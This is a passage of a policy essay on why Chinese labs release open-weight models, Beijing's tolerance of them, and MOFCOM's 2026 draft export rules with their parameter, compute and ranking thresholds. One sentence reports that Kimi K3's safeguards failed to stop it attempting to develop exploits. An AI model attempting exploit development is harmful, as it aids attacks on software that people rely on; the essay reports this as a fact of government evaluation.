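DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. Meinhardt and colleagues note that it came out of a private hedge fund and that Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention. They see the state mainly as an enabler that educated the engineers, funded research and helped build computing centres. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, likewise finds that AI models receive less direct state support than chips do. On this view, companies decided to publish their weights and the government went along.

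In the ChinaTalk interview that Cheung and Wang quote, Li Zixuan, the product director at Zhipu (now Z.ai), explained why the company moved to open models. Zhipu's flagship model was closed in 2024. After R1, its leaders saw that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money through an API. Li also cited trust, saying that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API".

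Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, publicly changed his mind about open release. Kotasthane and colleagues quote him saying in March 2024 that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational and that laggards might do it to stir things up. In August 2025, after Moonshot had published Kimi K2, he called openness partly a belief and partly a market strategy. He said it would not improve the base model but could bring customers, such as a startup that wanted to build a legal assistant. Alibaba has a different business reason, since its chairman, Joe Tsai, expects free models to increase demand for the computing that Alibaba sells. Once several good models were free, rivals like Baidu found it harder to keep theirs closed.

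Liang has given less commercial reasons. In a 2024 interview he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said contributing to it earned respect. He also thought a closed model gave only temporary protection against competitors. In 2026 he told investors DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open and could still make money, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. The evidence for this meeting is a transcript of uncertain origin. The Low Down's *Full Transcript of DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng’s Fundraising Meeting* traces it to a PDF that circulated on the Chinese internet, though the state-owned outlet Yicai also reported on it.

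By then Liang's aims had moved closer to the state's. In ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he appears to have settled into the role of national champion and speaks of a "historic mission" when discussing China's dependence on foreign hardware. Guiji Guancha Pro (2026) reports that the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund also joined DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Liang's earlier statements are therefore better evidence of why DeepSeek began publishing its models.

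*Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, from Ding's ChinAI newsletter, contains a 2025 translation of a *Beijing Cultural Review* editorial that presents DeepSeek's openness as an alternative to American monopolies. The editors credit this openness with making AI affordable for schools, hospitals and factories, and trust socialism to protect society from the harm AI might do. Ding found some of their comparisons "overly crude". The editorial is a political interpretation of DeepSeek's decision, written after the event, so it is weak evidence of the company's motives.

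In April 2026, Ding titled his issue on V4 "DeepSeek as Road Builder", which fits Liang's statement in 2024 that he wanted to advance a whole ecosystem. A May issue concerned the company's "Huawei-like" mission. Ding's translations help explain why DeepSeek publishes, but in this work he has not directly addressed why the censors accept open weights, and no issue from March to June 2026 was about that question.

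The best evidence that companies themselves chose whether to release their models openly is that their choices differed. ByteDance kept its models closed, Alibaba wavered and DeepSeek kept publishing. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* describes V4's permissive licence as an exception to a recent move by Chinese labs away from open source. Labs could hardly have made that move freely if Beijing had ordered them to publish. A ministry's instruction to a reluctant lab to publish would be strong evidence that Beijing made the choice.

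But companies choose within limits. Singer and Sheehan suspect that since R1's release, labs have become more reluctant to go against the Party's unspoken preferences. A lab that publishes its weights may be both following its own interests and guessing, correctly so far, what officials will accept.

### Whether a crackdown was ever likely

Webster doubts that Beijing's tolerance needs a special explanation. He suspects that people who expect a ban will wait in vain, as American scholars did for Chinese democracy. Foreign expectations of China have been wrong before. After R1's release, Ding told Fortune (2025) that many analysts, himself included, had been wrong about China's ability to make such breakthroughs.

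Still, analysts had reasons to expect a ban. During the crackdown that began in 2020, the government stopped Ant Group's share offering at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions. The CAC's retraining rule of 2023, though abandoned, was another reason. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* raised the possibility that officials would object to open models because they give the public a power to spread information that the state cannot easily moderate or withdraw.

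Some Chinese scholars share this concern. Cheung and Wang report that Gu Lingyun, a Beijing academic, raised the loss of control over published weights at a May 2026 roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Foreigners therefore did not simply invent the tension between open weights and censorship, even if they have been too quick to assume how Beijing would resolve it.

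Webster's objection works better against people who respond to each new release by saying that the crackdown has not come yet. No number of releases could prove them wrong unless they say what would trigger a ban and by when they expect it. Webster admits that he is not immune to this kind of speculation, and much of his article is about what might change officials' minds.

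## Forecasts of restriction and what happened in 2026

On 17 August 2026, Webster predicted that Beijing would curb open releases only if they created security risks that officials could not reduce by other means and that outweighed the economic and reputational benefits. Other analysts made their forecasts between April and August. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which controls technology exports, proposed rules that help show which forecasts were right.

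### What analysts expected

Webster thinks the risk of hacking could lead Beijing to restrict open-weight models. The American company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found long-standing flaws in widely used software, and gave access only to organizations it trusted. If a Chinese lab published the weights of a similar model, criminals and hostile states could use it too. But Webster doubts that even this would be enough to bring about restrictions, because China was already very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, and Washington can already use Mythos. The release would add a new danger only if some group had the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lacked only a better model. An American and British government analysis rated recent Chinese models well below the best American ones at offensive hacking, although Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from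 attempting to develop exploits.

He reasons similarly about biological and chemical weapons. A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might alarm China's leaders, but they could require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or train models to refuse, and still allow publication. Because Chinese labs trail American ones, Americans would also probably encounter a new danger first, giving Beijing time to block the next Chinese release.

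Cheung and Wang were more specific on 13 August, forecasting tiered governance in which developers release basic models freely, the state reviews frontier models before release, and the most sensitive models stay in China. The idea comes from Chinese legal scholars. At the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers of basic open-source technology should only have to file it with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help people make biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. The Z.ai engineer whom Cheung and Wang interviewed saw less need for such rules. He argued that few people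 have the computing power to do serious harm with the largest models, and that the United States, which has that power, already has better models.

Predictions of a broader clampdown go back to the release of R1, but they are vaguer. The consultancy Trivium China (2026) wrote on 25 July that Beijing might tighten controls on new open models and on the distribution of weights. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested to Webster that a major incident could lead officials to stop the most advanced open releases.

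Matt Sheehan of Carnegie expects openness to continue because it has too many political advantages for the Party to give up. His view appears in *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a late-July article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist. The article itself predicts that China will still publish many models but be less willing to share one of unprecedented power.

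Companies might also close their best models without any order from Beijing. According to The Strategist, ChinaTalk made this argument in April 2026, after some labs had begun to keep their newest weights private. ChinaTalk concluded that labs could not afford to go on training expensive models and giving them away.

### Private meetings and a public speech

MOFCOM was discussing limits before most of these forecasts appeared. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from early July, describes meetings over the previous month in which MOFCOM and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed. Two of Reuters' three anonymous sources said the limits might apply only to future models. One said officials had also talked about making the leak or theft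 of AI technology a national security offence and about restricting who may fund AI startups.

Two sources told Reuters that the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. Keeping Chinese models at home would not prevent that, but the fear helps explain why officials had come to see AI as a strategic asset. They were already protecting it in other ways. In April, the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China.

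Xi Jinping gave his speech on "open source and openness" in Shanghai on 17 July, ten days after the Reuters report. The Wall Street Journal was among those that read the speech as support for open models, while The Strategist agrees with Webster that the slogan is much broader. Xinhua, the state news agency, had applied the slogan to open chip designs in March, and the conference's governance meeting issued a statement asking governments to respect companies' own choices on matters such as intellectual property. Trivium focused more on Xi's call for new laws and risk-monitoring systems, and so predicted tighter controls.

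The speech is therefore weak evidence for either side. Officials' actions at the time are more informative, and Xi's praise of openness did not stop their work on the export rules. They had begun drafting the rules in the first half of the year, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary on the supposed "Chinese AI ban" from an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV.

### Announcement No. 48

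MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the rules on 16 October as Announcement No. 48. CNFOL's *两部门拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reprints the text with MOFCOM's answers to questions. The announcement contains a proposal and a duty that already applies.

The proposal is a draft revision of China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Companies could not export the 14 prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export the 26 restricted ones. The public had until 15 November to comment.

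The duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The duty also covers exports already under way. Each company decides whether its technology is on the list, then reports the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. An open release has no particular recipient and usually no price, so it does not fit these reporting requirements well.

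Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a feature for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, sets out the tests for large models. The draft would restrict a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's ten most capable.

The draft can also cover models of any size because of their training data. It would prohibit the export of models that provide services after training on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", two Chinese categories for data that bears on national security. The prohibited list also includes technology for generating malicious code with AI and high-performance agents built mainly for the military, core government work or critical infrastructure.

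The draft's exemptions are broad. It does not cover technology already made public through open release or academic papers. For new open releases, MOFCOM promises automatic licences and similar measures, so that companies can "basically" export as soon as they report. Companies can serve foreign users through an API, app or website without a licence, even with a restricted model, but they need one to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers. Installing it on their own cloud abroad may qualify for an automatic licence.

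### The tests applied to models

Kimi K3 is well over the size limit and probably meets the ranking test too, since independent evaluators placed it third among model families in July, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). But the draft would not restrict its weights, because Moonshot had already published them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, is under the size limit. Rong ranks it in the global top ten, which would be enough to restrict it if DeepSeek had not already published its weights as well.

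| Model | Parameters | Test met | Weights public | Position under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size, probably rank | Yes | Exempt |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Rank | Yes | Exempt |
| Baidu's Ernie 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Size | No | Licence needed to send weights abroad |
| Hypothetical successor to K3 | 3 trillion | Size | No | Near-automatic licence if published |

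The training test is harder for outsiders to apply. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of one) in the training text. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, probably several times more than it used. Labs that are short of chips will usually meet the size or ranking test first. A model's rank depends on the leaderboard, and MOFCOM did not name one in its explanation.

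Suppose Moonshot finishes a successor to K3 with 3 trillion parameters after the catalogue takes effect. The company could sell API access the same day without a licence. To provide a private copy to a bank in Frankfurt, it would have to apply for a licence and might face a real review. Releasing the weights publicly would also require a licence, but MOFCOM promises to grant that one almost automatically, and the bank could then download the weights freely.

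That result makes more sense if Beijing wants to prevent private deals like the sale of Manus while protecting open release than if its main aim is to keep strong models in China. Rong sees the Manus case as an important reason for the controls. Manus developed its technology in China and moved to Singapore before selling itself to Meta, and the registration duty covers this kind of change in ownership.

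Still, the draft would add a formal step before publication at which officials could stop a release. A change of policy could end the promise of automatic licences, and the word "basically" leaves room for exceptions. This supports the view in Thorbecke's Straits Times column that the draft is a warning.

Yuyuan Tantian reported that by 23 October, a week after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. The account doesn't name the models or quote any company that had trouble, and a state outlet trying to calm fears of a ban had good reason to choose easy cases. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told the outlet that the AI entries had changed since an earlier draft and that many of the companies' suggestions were adopted in the published version. Companies now mostly wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

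Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics pointed out that export control does not usually mean an export ban, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Wendy Cutler, an American trade expert, was more concerned about U.S. retaliation. Analysts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) called the revision routine for a country that now exports technology as well as importing it. Rong calls it a new stage in which China puts "technological sovereignty" first. Xu's reading fits open weights best because the draft treats them so lightly.

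### How the forecasts fared

The predicted broad clampdown had not come by early December. DeepSeek's 3 December policy on approving weights for release would make little sense if the company expected a ban. Trivium's milder forecast was more accurate, because developers of the largest models now have to deal with MOFCOM before they publish.

Cheung and Wang came closest to predicting the form of the rules. Models below the thresholds need no export licence, models above them do, and some technologies may not be exported at all. But MOFCOM's draft is much more lenient on open release than Chen's proposal, since it offers frontier open-source technology a near-automatic licence where Chen wanted a security assessment. The strictest tier also depends mainly on a model's training data and intended use, so even the most capable model in the world could be published if it avoided core data and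 prohibited uses. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology only partly matches Huang's list of unpublishable models.

Cheung and Wang also had evidence to draw on, since by August Reuters had reported the ministry's meetings and Yuyuan Tantian had begun explaining the logic of tiers to the public. Their forecast was less risky than it sounds because "tiered governance" covers most outcomes between a total ban and complete freedom. The same is true of The Strategist's prediction of a mixture.

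Sheehan has been right so far about the direction of policy. MOFCOM gives open release better terms than many private transfers and says it wants to support an open-source ecosystem. It also promises extra help for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Sheehan's argument rests on this kind of political advantage. A refusal to license a leading lab's open release would be the clearest sign that the advantage no longer outweighs Beijing's other concerns.

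ChinaTalk's commercial forecast has a mixed record. Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, then Qwen 3.7, and Baidu kept Ernie 5.0 closed. But on 19 July Alibaba said it would open Qwen 3.8, and it then published even the "Max" version. The Strategist says Xi's speech two days earlier was the likely reason. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since it followed Moonshot in seeking a share of revenue from outside companies that host the model. ChinaTalk was right that free release is expensive, but charging hosts may let labs recover some of the cost without closing their models. Moonshot staff told The Strategist's author in May that their researchers favoured openness while the marketing team wanted the revenue of a closed model, so labs are likely to have the same argument over each new model.

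Webster's forecast remains largely untested, because no Chinese model is known to have caused the kind of disaster he describes. MOFCOM's reasons for its proposed controls resemble his. The ministry warns that hostile groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure and says it wants to keep AI under human control. It proposed the controls before any such disaster, but they barely restrict open release, which Webster expected officials to leave alone until the risks were much greater.

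### Did censorship play a part?

Neither MOFCOM's explanation nor Reuters' account of the summer meetings mentions political content. The tests measure computing power, size, rank and the sensitivity of training data, so a small model could be exported without a licence even if it gave uncensored answers about Tiananmen. A 3-trillion-parameter model would need a licence whatever its political content.

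The export rules also cover almost the opposite activities to the Interim Measures, which apply to public services in China. MOFCOM controls the transfer of weights abroad but exempts chatbots and APIs that serve foreigners. The CAC did not issue Announcement No. 48, so the two systems also have different administrators.

Export controls would also be a poor tool for censorship, because they don't apply when a person in Chengdu gets a model from a Chinese website and retrains it. Officials may have had political worries they did not mention, and a licence gives them a chance to act on those later. If MOFCOM blocked a model because of its answers about Taiwan or Xi, that would show censorship had become part of export control. But the published rules and the registrations reported in October point to other concerns, mainly cyberattacks and the loss of valuable technology to foreign owners.
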